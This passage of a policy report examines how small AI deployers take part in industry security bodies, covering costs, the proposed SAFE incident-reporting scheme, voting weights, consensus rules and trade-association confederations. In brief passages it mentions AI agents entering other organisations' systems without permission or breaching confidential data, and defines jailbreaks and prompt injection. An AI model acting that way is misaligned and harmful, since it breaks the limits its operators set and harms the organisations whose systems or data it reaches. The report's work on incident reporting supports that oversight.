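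Nvidia's influence was another worry. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group. In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which describes its own governance as neutral. Vaughan-Nichols expected the move to make others more willing to contribute code and research, and it should help with that. But it does not change which members can spare engineers to do the work, and those members will probably still have the most influence.

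The Open Secure AI Alliance's main proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Staff at Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), they modelled it on NASA's aviation safety reporting system and proposed that no single company or part of the industry should control the findings. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft would admit deployers and business customers as well as model developers, cloud companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure.

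SAFE members would take on real duties. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what they would have to report. It includes cases in which an AI system gets into another organisation's system without permission or breaches confidential information, and it applies whether or not anyone intended the breach. A member would have to

- tell affected organisations as soon as possible,
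- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days,
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and
- report on its repairs within 90 days.

It would also have to keep evidence such as prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held. The draft gives no legal protection to a company that reports something damaging about itself. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but companies have little reason to oppose a draft that does not yet bind them.

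### What a place costs

For a small firm, dues usually cost less than the staff time spent taking part. Suppose one employee spends half a day a week, or 26 days a year, reading an industry body's drafts, writing comments and joining calls. At an assumed $800 a day for a skilled employee, that time costs $20,800, eight times the $2,600 in dues that CoSAI charges the smallest firms. Some bodies may require less time, but at the same daily rate, staff time would cost more than those dues after 3.25 days a year.

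The next table adds the cost of this time to CoSAI's dues.

| Employees | Dues per employee | Time per employee | Total per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $289 | $2,311 | $2,600 |
| 20 | $315 | $1,040 | $1,355 |
| 100 | $125 | $208 | $333 |
| 500 | $38 | $42 | $80 |
| 2,000 | $15.75 | $10.40 | $26.15 |

The nine-person firm pays about 18 times as much in dues per employee as the firm of 2,000, and its total cost per employee is about 100 times as high when staff time is included. For the largest firms, the dues cost more than one person's half-day, but those firms can also afford to send several people, which gives them more influence over the drafts.

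The bodies overlap, so a firm may need to follow more than one. If the 20-person firm joined CoSAI, the AI Alliance's association and the Agentic AI Foundation, it would pay $17,550 a year in dues. Spending half a day a week on each would take up one and a half days of an employee's week and cost another $62,400 a year, bringing the total to almost $80,000.

SAFE's duties could add sudden costs. Suppose the firm's software emails one patient's summary to another patient. The draft rules would probably make this reportable as a breach of confidential information. If two employees spent the four business days investigating and writing the first report, their time would cost $6,400, slightly more than the firm's annual CoSAI dues. The firm would have to investigate a leak of patient data anyway, and privacy law may set its own deadlines. But a large company has staff for this work, while the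 firm would probably have to stop work on its product.

### Other barriers and some remedies

Confidentiality is difficult for firms that handle other people's data. The evidence SAFE members would keep includes prompts, and this firm's prompts are patient notes. It would have to remove personal details before sharing the notes, or get permission from its clinics. Bodies that exchange details of unfixed security flaws also need members that can store those details safely. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed its information-sharing agreement and have large security teams.

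Legal review is another cost that depends little on a firm's size. Without legal protection for reports to SAFE, a careful company would ask a lawyer to check what it admits in each report. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under competition and export-control law. If Google's and Microsoft's lawyers need that guidance, a firm with no lawyer on staff will have to pay outside counsel, who may be just as unsure.

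Small firms that travel to industry events pay for staff time as well as fares. The Agentic AI Foundation held its October 2026 conference in San Jose, and the AI Alliance has held gatherings in Paris and Delhi. A three-day trip would use $2,400 of staff time, on top of flights and hotels. The Agentic AI Foundation gives its Silver members 20% off conference registration, but most of the cost of attending remains.

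Industry bodies have tried to make participation cheaper, most simply by reducing or waiving dues, as CoSAI does for technical work. But a full waiver would cut the nine-person firm's total cost by only 11%, from $23,400 to $20,800. The 20-person firm would save 23%. Waivers also tend to go to universities and non-profits, as in the Agentic AI Foundation, though a start-up may have just as little money.

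Observer status lets an organisation follow discussions without a member's duties or powers. The SAFE draft offers it to government agencies, but small firms might also find it useful, since they could learn what is coming without having to report every incident. However, observers still have to spend time on meetings, and they cannot block a rule they dislike.

Sharing a delegate saves far more. CoSAI charges a non-profit trade association only $1,300. If an association of 50 small deployers joined and sent one person for half a day a week, the total would be $22,100, or $442 per firm. The 20-person firm would pay $27,100 to do the same alone. However, the delegate would need to understand 50 different products, and firms that paid nothing would also benefit from the delegate's work.

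Written comment is the cheapest way to take part, and even the Frontier Model Forum allows it. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited outside experts and organisations to comment by 21 December 2026. The framework rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards, by how much dangerous capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to find and use. A small firm could read the framework and write a useful comment in two days, at a cost of $1,600.

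However, comments usually come late in the process. The forum's members had already chosen the four categories and published version 1.0, and the forum will consult those members when it reviews the comments. The SAFE drafters asked for comments earlier, on a first draft they expected to change. They also took comments publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so a small firm can see whether anyone else has raised the same problem. This makes it harder for the drafters to ignore a complaint that many firms share.

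### Small bodies and open ones

The forum has a good argument for staying small when its members exchange dangerous information. A jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, and every extra company that knows about it could leak it. Six companies form 15 pairs that have to trust each other, while 120 companies form 7,140. In March 2025, the forum's guidance on biological risks similarly proposed that developers publish some evaluation results, show others only to trusted expert networks and keep the rest private.

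Expertise is another good reason to keep membership small. To judge how serious a jailbreak is, someone needs to have seen many and know what the model can do without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that information channels should focus on a few meaningful signals, because important warnings can get lost in a growing volume of technical detail. He also argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions. He was discussing channels between companies and government, not the forum's admissions, but the same reasoning supports a small forum.

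Speed is a weak reason to restrict membership, because a large body can still draft quickly. The Open Secure AI Alliance already had more than 120 members when it published its SAFE draft, eight days after its launch. It could publish that soon because a few companies led the writing. An open body can leave drafting to a small group and still let everyone else object. Getting a large membership to agree on a final text is harder, and a body of six should usually do that faster.

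Excluded companies object most strongly when a small group sets rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made this kind of complaint in September. He also warned that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Cohere competes with those laboratories, and Gomez was responding to their public appeals, not the forum's admission rules. His objection has little force against a private exchange of jailbreaks but more against published guidance, which regulators and large customers may come to expect every company to follow.

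Deployers can also argue that their expertise is relevant to much of this guidance, such as the brief on security practices for AI agents that the forum published in June 2026. They can add to developers' knowledge of how attackers manipulate a model, because they know which permissions their staff really give an agent and how long a mistake goes unnoticed. The SAFE draft calls for incident reviews that cover monitoring and human operations as well as models, which nobody could do properly without deployers.

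Meserole's own testimony gives them some support. He said the new cyber capabilities matter most for small and under-resourced operators in sectors such as water, energy, healthcare and local government. Hardly any of those operators could join the forum. They need advice they can follow with the staff they have, even if they don't need to see every unfixed jailbreak. Six companies with large security teams are poorly placed to judge what advice these operators can use.

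## Voting rules, reserved seats and dissent

A firm that has joined an industry body and can spare someone to attend still has to get its view into the collective position. Someone puts the subject on the agenda, someone drafts the position, the members or their representatives approve it, and an officer signs it. Voting rules govern only the approval, so a small firm may already have lost its argument while the agenda was being set or the position drafted.

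### From the agenda to the signature

DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association in Brussels, leaves much of its drafting to policy groups of members. Under its *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023), a group should normally take up a topic only if at least 10% of its members are prepared to help discuss or write the paper. In a 60-member group, a member that wanted a paper on how AI developers should respond to deployers' error reports would normally need five others willing to spend staff time on it. The rule stops groups from taking on work that nobody will do, but it also favours topics that interest companies with staff to spare.

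ETSI, which writes European telecoms standards, has a lower threshold for proposals. Four members can propose a new European standard (ETSI, 2026). ETSI also announces the draft agenda for board meetings to all members at least 30 days ahead, so a small firm has time to object to an item even if it could not have added one.

The company that writes the first draft has an advantage because everyone else has to argue for changes to it. DIGITALEUROPE gives each member one vote in a policy group but lets members send any reasonable number of staff. At CoSAI, the AI security consortium, editors called maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, anyone can become a maintainer, whether or not their employer pays dues.

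CoSAI follows the rules of its host, OASIS Open. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), the governing board must give contributors 14 days' notice before it votes on a release or specification, and an electronic ballot stays open for at least seven days. A firm that spends half a day a week on CoSAI therefore has two half-days to study the text before voting can start. The board may also suspend the voting rights of members who are repeatedly absent until they earn them back. This keeps absentees from holding up decisions, but it is most likely to affect firms that have no staff to send to meetings.

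A letter signed by a trade association can hide disagreement among its members. In September 2025 the president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association in Washington, wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of 80 companies. In a footnote, ITI (2025) described the letter as its members' collective opinion and not the position of any one company. A senator's staff would learn from the letter how many companies ITI represents, but not which of them wrote it, had no opinion or disagreed.

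### How three bodies count votes

CoSAI gives one vote on its governing board to each paying organisation and one to its technical steering committee. A nine-person firm has the same vote as a premier member, which pays about 27 times as much in dues. People who contribute for free have no vote on the board.

Giving each member an equal vote weakens the case for sharing a delegate. An association of 50 small deployers can join cheaply, but it gets only one vote. If its members had 20 staff each and joined separately, they would have 50 votes and together pay $315,000 in dues.

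CoSAI's board normally decides by consensus, but a specification needs a special majority. OASIS's *Special Majority* defines this, for its technical committees, as at least two-thirds of voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board of 40 where everyone votes, 11 opponents could defeat a specification that has 29 supporters. A few large developers therefore can't pass a specification on their own. Small firms would also gain little by outvoting them, because CoSAI can't make developers adopt a specification they voted against.

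ETSI's members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, most decisions in the general assembly of all members need 71% of the votes cast. Votes are weighted, with small firms having 3 each and other companies between 4 and 29, depending on their turnover from electronic communications.

ETSI's voting weights rise much more slowly than turnover. A company with a turnover of €8.1 billion has 29 votes and one with €135 million has 4, so 60 times the turnover brings only about seven times the votes. Larger members also pay higher fees, and in 2025 ETSI charged the smallest firms €3,150 for their 3 votes. A corporate group can vote only once, however many of its subsidiaries have joined, so a large company cannot gain votes by enrolling them. For European standards, ETSI uses national votes instead, so a company has to express its view through its country's delegation or standards organisation.

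DIGITALEUROPE has two classes of member, companies and national trade associations. Each company has one vote, whatever its size, and the associations of each country share three votes. A decision of the general assembly normally needs two-thirds of the votes in each class, so neither class can override the other. In January 2024, the members were 109 companies and 41 associations (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024).

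This protects small firms only indirectly. A company has to be a "significant player" in the European industry to join DIGITALEUROPE directly, so most small firms can enter only through a national association. But DIGITALEUROPE also expects its member companies to belong to a national association wherever they have major operations. A large company therefore votes in the company class and can also argue its case inside the national associations, which vote in the other class.

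The class rule applies only in the general assembly. In the policy groups, which write positions, each member has one vote and votes are not counted separately by class. If every 2024 member took part in a group, the associations would hold 27% of the votes, but they would need more than a third to block a position.

### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Imagine an industry body with three large members, with 4 votes each, and three small ones, with 1 each. A motion needs 8 of the 15 votes. Any two large members can pass it, while one large member and all three small ones have only 7 votes, so the small members never decide the result even though they hold 20% of the votes.

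The Banzhaf power index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf set out in 1965, measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. With *n* members, the others can vote yes or no in 2^(*n* − 1) combinations, or 32 in a body of six. The index is the share of these combinations in which the motion passes if the member votes yes and fails if the member votes no.

A large member decides the result whenever exactly one of the other two large members votes yes, which happens in 2 of the 4 ways those two can vote. The small members can vote in 8 ways, none of which affects the result, so the large member is decisive in 2 × 8 = 16 of the 32 cases. Its index is 50%, and a small member's index is 0.

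Now suppose that at least two of the three small members must also agree. A large member's vote is then decisive only when exactly one of the other two large members and at least two small members vote yes. The other two large members can meet this condition in 2 ways and the small members in 4, so the vote is decisive in 2 × 4 = 8 cases, or 25%. Each small member is also decisive in 8 cases, so all six members have equal power, even though each large one has four times as many votes as a small one.

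Protecting the small members also means that the body passes fewer motions. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, at least two of the three large members vote yes half the time, so half of all motions would pass under the original rule. Now most of the small members must agree too, which also happens half the time, so the share falls to 25%.

The table compares these rules with three others for the same six members.

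| Rule | Power of a large member | Power of a small member | Motions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 votes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Small members get 2 votes each; 10 of 18 votes | 44% | 19% | 50% |
| One member, one vote; 4 of 6 votes | 31% | 31% | 34% |
| 8 of 15 votes and two of the three small members | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Unanimity | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Giving each small member a second vote does not lead to fewer decisions. Two large members then have only 8 of the 10 votes they need, so they need the support of either the third large member or a small one. The small members gain some influence but no veto, because the three large members together still have 12 votes and can pass a motion that every small member opposes.

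One member, one vote gives every member more power than the rule with two majorities, and more motions pass, but it protects each class less well. Three large members and one small one can outvote the other two small ones. Companies that pay most of the dues might refuse to accept the reverse, in which three small members and one large one outvote the other two large ones.

The second-majority rule blocks only motions that at least two of the three small members oppose, so most small firms are glad when these motions fail. Their failure harms the large members and sometimes the public. For example, small firms might block a motion to require faster reports of AI incidents because they have nobody to write the reports.

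Members have often bargained at length over a draft before they vote on it, so a yes vote is more likely than a coin toss would suggest. If each member is 80% likely to vote yes, the original rule passes 90% of motions and the rule with two majorities passes 80%. The added protection blocks far fewer additional motions when members settle most of their differences first.

Suppose that, under ETSI's voting weights, three of the largest companies, with 29 votes each, face 12 small firms with 3 votes each. The large companies have 87 of the 123 votes, or 70.7%, which is short of the 71% they need to pass a proposal. The small firms can therefore block it, but only if all 12 vote against it. If one stays away, the large companies have 87 of 120 votes, or 72.5%, and win.

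In that meeting of 15, a large company has a Banzhaf index of about 25% and a small firm about 1%. The large company has fewer than ten times as many votes but is about 25 times as likely to decide the result. A real assembly also has members with weights in between, which would change these figures.

ETSI allows proxy voting, so small firms can at least avoid losing because they are absent. A member that cannot attend may give its vote to another member, and each member may carry up to three such votes besides its own. Three people could therefore cast the votes of all 12 small firms.

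### Reserved seats

A reserved seat is a place on a governing board that only a certain class of member may fill. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, reserves seats for small firms. DIGITALEUROPE divides its whole board this way, with ten seats for companies and ten for national associations (*Governance & Team*).

DIGITALEUROPE's board sets priorities and approves major policy positions, normally by consensus. If it votes, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, which is 14 of 20 members when everyone is present. The ten company representatives therefore need support from at least four association representatives to win a vote, and vice versa.

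Three seats for small firms on such a board would do much less, because any 14 of the other 17 members could pass a decision without them. Small firms would need seven seats to block a decision on their own. A few seats still have some value because their holders see drafts early and can raise problems before the large members settle on a text.

It also matters who elects the holder of a reserved seat. If all members vote, the large ones can choose the small firm that gives them the least trouble. DIGITALEUROPE avoids this by having each class elect its own representatives. Its *Official ballot form* (2026) lists nine candidates for six company seats and nine for seven association seats. The company candidates came from firms such as SAP, Siemens, Cisco and Nokia, as expected under the admission rule. The president and vice-president must come from different classes, but each post had only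 one candidate.

CoSAI's steering committee includes appointed seats for academics, non-profits and governments but none for small companies, which have to rely on their equal vote on the governing board.

### How consensus weakens a text

In its strictest form, consensus lets any member block a text, which seems to give a small firm the best protection but also lets the most reluctant member set the terms. Suppose six companies are negotiating a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents, and the shortest deadlines they would accept are 2, 4, 4, 10, 30 and 60 days. The shortest deadline all six can agree on is 60 days. Under a two-thirds rule, the four companies that accept 10 days could set that deadline.

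The companies might also find 60 days embarrassing and write "promptly" instead. Each could then sign the text and keep its own deadline, so a government that asked the industry for a workable rule would learn very little from the answer.

A small firm's veto is also weaker than it looks. Other members may rewrite a text to satisfy a frontier developer because they need that company, but declare consensus despite a 20-person firm's objection. ETSI's definition of consensus requires only that no "important part of the concerned interest" keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, and a firm of 20 would struggle to show that it meets that description on its own. ETSI's rules also require that "care shall be taken to protect minority rights", but this clause lays down no procedure for doing so.

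DIGITALEUROPE counts a text as agreed by consensus unless members with more than 10% of the votes cast in a group keep opposing it. It asks members to keep opposing a text only if a "highly important interest" of theirs is at stake, and to give their reasons in writing. The purpose, according to its by-laws, is to reach "meaningful, and not lowest common denominator, positions".

Consensus still has a practical advantage in a body with little authority over its members. A company that loses the vote on a 10-day deadline may ignore it. If the two most reluctant companies in the example did so, the stricter rule would produce faster reports from four companies and possibly none from the other two.

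### Ways to keep disagreement visible

An association can publish a majority view together with the objections to it. At DIGITALEUROPE, this depends on the number of opponents. In a policy group where 60 members vote,

- up to 6 opponents count as consensus, and the association may record their objections internally but does not publish them;
- from 7 to 20 opponents, the association can publish its position but has to note their reservations if they ask; and
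- with 21 or more, there is no common position, though staff may publish a paper that sets out the conflicting views and the reasons for each.

The association's director general approves the wording of a minority view. A seventh opponent can determine whether an objection is published or leaves no public record. A small firm may therefore use its time better by finding a seventh member to object than by trying to win the vote.

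Officials can learn from a published objection that companies disagree and why, which may help them more than a vague text that everyone signed. The objection also weakens the association's authority somewhat, since a government can quote one part of the industry against another. Publishing can also be risky for the objectors. For example, a deployer that depends on one developer's model may not want to criticise that developer in print.

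DIGITALEUROPE also lets members with a particular interest publish their own position in its name. The position must not conflict with the association's general principles, other members whose interests it affects must have a chance to state their reservations, and the director general must approve it. A group of deployers could use this procedure to ask developers for a fixed response time on error reports without first persuading every developer to agree.

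A simpler option is an opt-out, in which a letter carries only the names of companies that agree with it. American technology companies wrote such a letter in July 2026 to support open-weight models. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign directly, and readers could see its absence from the list. ITI's footnote is less useful to members because it distances all 80 companies from the letter equally and does not identify any that disagreed.

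Another solution is to limit a body to topics on which its members mostly agree. CoSAI's charter (2024) covered model theft, the poisoning of training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. It left out misinformation, bias, hateful content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Hardly any company benefits when criminals steal models, so rivals can cooperate on security without first agreeing on what content a model should be allowed to produce.

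The restriction excludes much of what the 20-person firm worries about. CoSAI's scope does not cover hallucinations, such as the firm's software inventing a dosage in a patient's summary. The firm could not use its vote to change this, because OASIS's rules allow the board to clarify or narrow a project's scope but not widen it.

A body could also put frontier developers and downstream deployers in separate chambers and require a majority in each. This is the two-majority rule from the six-member example, with deployers in place of small members. Neither group could then publish a position on liability that most members of the other group opposed.

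Such chambers would need a rule for companies that belong in both. Google, Microsoft and Amazon train models and also build products on them, and voting in both chambers could let them weaken the protection that separate chambers provide. The body could adapt ETSI's limit of one vote per corporate group by making each group choose one chamber. The deployers' chamber would still contain both large banks and the 20-person firm, so it would face the same questions about votes and seats as the whole body.

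### Members who leave

In the autumn of 2009, three power companies, Pacific Gas & Electric, PNM Resources and Exelon, resigned from the US Chamber of Commerce within three weeks over its opposition to a climate bill. Apple followed on 5 October. Roll Call's *Apple Leaves U.S. Chamber Over Climate Change Spat* (2009) quotes Apple's letter, in which the company supported limits on greenhouse gases and called it "frustrating to find the Chamber at odds with us".

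Nike gave up its seat on the US Chamber of Commerce's board but remained a member. It complained that the Chamber had not represented the board's range of views, according to a statement in Inside Climate News' *Nike Joins Exodus from US Chamber of Commerce Board* (2009). Nike thought it could do more for climate legislation from inside the Chamber's committees. This is a reason not to expect too much from reserved seats, since Nike had a seat and still could not get its view into the Chamber's position.

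The Chamber held its position at first. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2009) that it opposed the bill, not climate policy in general. He called it a "consensus-driven organization" that would keep representing "the broad majority of our membership", and suggested some companies stood to gain more than others from the options under discussion. The Chamber's president, Tom Donohue, was "not particularly worried" and blamed an organised campaign by environmental groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Chamber of Commerce president shrugs off defections*.

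A similar break happened in AI in September 2026, when Anthropic left ITI. Curi reported that ITI had written to Congress's armed services committees asking them to drop three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review certain export licences. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

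The dispute was more about national security and trade than model testing, but it split AI companies in a way that no joint statement could represent them all. Supporters of the bills wanted to keep advanced chips from China's military and AI laboratories. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American companies in world markets. In its 2025 letter, it had already warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their own products as free of tracking. ITI's members include Nvidia, which sells the chips, as well as Google and OpenAI.

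ITI explained Anthropic's departure by citing the "broad consensus position" of its members, much as the Chamber had done in 2009. Even under DIGITALEUROPE's rules, a position opposed by one company in 80 (1.25%) would count as consensus, and the association would not publish the objection. Readers of a collective position may therefore not learn of a single dissenter, however large, unless it speaks for itself. Anthropic's resignation made its disagreement public, but ITI now has one fewer member who might argue against its next letter.

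Some associations make it slower to resign in protest. Apple left the Chamber with immediate effect, but a member of DIGITALEUROPE must give at least one full financial year's notice and keep paying dues until it leaves. The notice period gives the association steadier income and both sides time to settle the dispute, but it also means that a small firm pays for another year of positions it opposes.

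## Confederations and other associations of associations

Anthropic could make its disagreement with ITI public by resigning. A firm of 20 people seldom belongs to an association like ITI and is more likely to join one in its own country or trade, which may belong to a confederation. The firm's view then passes through several organisations before it reaches officials, and each organisation combines it with the views of others.

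### From one firm to the negotiating table

Suppose that in one month the firm that sells software to clinics finds 14 summaries in which the model left out a dosage. It reports the fault to the developer and gets no answer. It would like a rule requiring developers to reply to such reports within ten working days.

Member firms are the first to filter what an association hears. When an engineer finds a fault, the founder decides whether to spend a day writing to the association about it or to work around it and get on with the product. Associations therefore hear little about problems their members have patched, even though another firm may not notice the same problem in time.

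The national association's policy staff then compare the complaint with others. Members that sell accounting software have no interest in dosages, but some have also waited weeks for a developer to reply. The staff therefore ask for "prompt" answers to error reports. More firms support this request than the original one, but it leaves out the dosages and the ten days.

A confederation's policy group has to agree on a text that suits associations from many countries, some of which may have model developers as members. A request for "prompt answers" to reports might become a request for "better exchange of information along the supply chain", which a developer could satisfy without answering any reports.

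Finally, the confederation's negotiators decide what to press for when they meet officials, since they have more requests than time. DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025), on its budget for 2026, lists eight top policy areas and about 20 issues in a second category. If an official offers a concession on one point in return for silence on another, the negotiators will probably drop a point that few members ranked highly.

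Much of this filtering is useful. No official could read a letter from each of the 45,000 firms that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance says it represents, and an association that gets the same complaint from six firms learns that they share a problem, which none of the six knew. But the official no longer learns how often the fault occurs or exactly what would fix it. Associations could reduce this loss with little effort by attaching the original complaints, with patients' names removed, to what they send up.

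Information also has to pass from a confederation through its member associations to their firms. DIGITALEUROPE's by-laws require members to keep draft position papers confidential while they belong and for two years after they leave. Members may not show a draft to "any third party" without permission, and the by-laws do not specify whether the firms inside a member association count as third parties. A cautious association might consult its firms in general terms before drafting starts and show them the text only after publication.

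### How two rounds of voting can reverse a majority

Suppose a confederation of three associations, each with five member firms, must decide whether to accept a rule that makes deployers liable for a model's mistakes. The firms vote inside their associations, and each association then casts one vote.

| Association | Firms in favour | Firms against | Association's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Yes |
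| B | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 5 | No |
| Total | 6 | 9 | Yes, by 2 to 1 |

The confederation accepts the rule although nine of the 15 firms oppose it. Associations A and B each vote for the rule by a one-firm majority, while C has only one vote against it, even though all of C's firms are opposed. Requiring the support of two-thirds of the associations would not change the result, because two of the three support the rule.

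Association C's third of the votes also would not block the position under DIGITALEUROPE's consensus rule. C could have its reservations published, but an official who read them would learn that one association dissented, not that nine firms did.

The same method can defeat a proposal that most firms want. If the firms in three associations split 5–0, 2–3 and 2–3, nine of the 15 are in favour, but the confederation votes no because two of the three associations are opposed.

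If each firm decided by tossing a coin, the result of the two rounds of voting would go against the majority of firms about 13% of the time. The distortion can be bigger when there are more firms and associations. A proposal needs the support of just over half the firms in just over half the associations, so with many large associations of equal size, it can pass with little more than a quarter of all firms. If the confederation belongs to another confederation, the minimum falls to about an eighth.

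The simplest remedy is for each association to report its members' vote count to the confederation. Associations A, B and C would still vote two to one in favour, but the confederation's board would see that the firms had voted nine to six against and could reopen the question. It could also tell officials the count.

A stronger remedy is to let a delegation split its vote. If each association has five votes and casts them as its firms did, the rule fails by nine to six. But a divided association then loses most of its influence, because a 3–2 split gives one side a net gain of only one vote. Its staff may also find it harder to bargain with other associations if they can't promise all five votes.

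Both remedies depend on associations polling their firms. If an association of 500 firms gets 12 replies, seven in favour, it should report those numbers and not cast 500 votes. Giving votes in proportion to membership would also reward associations for padding their membership lists. A confederation could avoid some of these problems by keeping one vote per association but also requiring support from a majority of the firms that replied, which would have blocked the liability rule in the example.

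### Two European confederations for smaller firms

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance admits only associations, clusters and innovation hubs. Individual firms can instead join a separate European Digital Innovators Club, according to the alliance's *Associations membership* page. In December 2024 the alliance reported having 29 national and regional associations as members (*Elected representatives to drive Europe's digital future*, 2024).

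The chain can be longer than three steps. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Members & Partners* page lists six full and 14 associate members, some of which have member associations of their own. Assintel, an Italian association of technology firms, is an associate member and also belongs to another associate member, the Italian DIGITAL SME Alliance. The European alliance itself belongs to SMEunited, a confederation for small firms in all trades. On the longest of these routes, an Assintel member's concern passes through four organisations before it reaches an official.

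The overlap makes it hard to know whether the total of 45,000 counts some firms twice. The membership is also broader than the alliance's name suggests. It includes Ireland's national agency for workforce learning and, through the Italian alliance, an association of companies that build and maintain lifts. Some of these members may have little to say about testing AI models, but they add to the number of firms the alliance can cite.

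The alliance has few resources for such a large constituency. Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a profile compiled from company filings, gives a gross margin of about €1.4 million for 2024. The alliance also runs EU-funded projects (European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *About us*). Project money can keep a poor association running, but the projects may leave staff less time to work on drafts about AI.

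The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's main requests on AI are practical. In its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, 60 companies and associations asked for fines, standards and regulatory sandboxes to be suited to small firms. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The alliance developed the proposals with a focus group of members, so some firms could contribute their own wording.

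The European AI Forum, founded in 2023, is a confederation of national AI associations. It had ten full members in March 2026, including Germany's KI Bundesverband, Hub France IA and AI Sweden, and a Slovenian association joined in June. In the forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), its board claims to represent more than 3,000 AI companies in one paragraph and more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs in another. The forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) gives the same number for companies, research institutions and individual experts combined. The letter names the member associations but does not state the forum's income.

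The forum's president, Daniel Abbou, also manages the German association (European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter*), and the German association's name is at the foot of each page of the letter. Similarly, the DIGITAL SME Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, also heads its German member. Sharing people in this way probably lets a small confederation get its letters written. It also gives German firms a more direct route to the confederation, while firms elsewhere depend on their own association to speak up for them.

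The forum set out its requests on the AI Act in the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025). It wanted to

- postpone the duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 24 months,
- let small firms use simplified documents to show that they comply,
- treat a product that has completed a sandbox as complying with the Act, and
- let companies report an incident once, through a single EU channel.

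A deployer with 20 staff would benefit from most of this list, but a request further down the paper could hurt it. To protect non-commercial developers of open models, the forum proposed that "compliance duties should rest with commercial deployers". If the clinic-software firm switched to such a model, it would carry duties that it might prefer to share. The proposal is a reasonable way to protect volunteers who publish a model for free, but it required a confederation that speaks for both developers and deployers to favour the developers on this point.

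### Companies and associations in DIGITALEUROPE

DIGITALEUROPE has 137 corporate members and 45 national associations from 36 countries, and counts more than 56,000 businesses in all. Each country has three votes in the general assembly, however many firms it has, which makes 108 votes in total. If everyone votes, a two-thirds majority in the associations' class requires 72 votes, equal to the full votes of 24 countries. Associations from the same country must share its three votes, so an association of small firms may have only a fraction of the vote that a general technology association has in a neighbouring country.

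Seats on the board are scarcer. Associations from the same country have to agree on a single candidate, so the ten association seats cover at most ten countries and leave at least 26 without one. The by-laws also require board members to act in the interests of DIGITALEUROPE, whoever employs them, so a national association's chief executive does not sit on the board to carry out that association's instructions.

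Companies pay for most of DIGITALEUROPE's work. In the memorandum, it budgets €10.1 million in income for 2026, including €7.4 million from memberships. It values two full memberships at €110,000, or €55,000 each. At that rate, the 120 companies it had as members in February 2026 would pay €6.6 million, almost nine-tenths of membership income. The associations have half of the board and an equal say in the assembly, but DIGITALEUROPE would lose far more money if the companies left than if the associations did.

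Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, has repeatedly described DIGITALEUROPE as a voice for large American technology companies. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied that these companies are "a small part of a broad membership base" that includes manufacturing, healthcare and energy. It also said that all corporate members pay the same fee and that it has a strict policy of one member, one vote.

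The reply is largely fair about the membership, though the voting policy it describes does not quite match how votes are divided by country in the general assembly. DIGITALEUROPE's *Membership Survey* (2025) also shows how international the companies are. On one question, 32 European, 29 American and 16 Japanese corporate members responded. Fewer than half of these companies were European, but that does not mean the rest are all "Big Tech", and a Japanese manufacturer may disagree with Google on many issues.

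The stated AI positions particularly suit regulated manufacturers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) asked lawmakers to move sectors that already have product-safety laws into a different part of the AI Act, so that those laws and their regulators would handle AI. The signatories based their argument on small firms' costs, citing a European Commission analysis that puts compliance at up to €319,000 for a small firm that develops a high-risk system, plus up to €150,000 a year.

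These costs would ruin a firm of 20, which is a strong argument for relief. But the proposed change would also cover large manufacturers, and the small firm might lose a protection. The Act's requirement of a written agreement with the model's supplier would no longer apply directly, so medical-device law would have to repeat it. A proposal written by small deployers would probably have kept that requirement and cut the paperwork.

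DIGITALEUROPE called for a delay to the high-risk duties in *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, warned on the same day that rushing the amendments through would leave deeper problems unresolved (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). EU lawmakers nevertheless reached a political agreement on the amendments on 7 May, and the European Commission (2026) welcomed the agreement.

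### Sponsors and overlapping memberships

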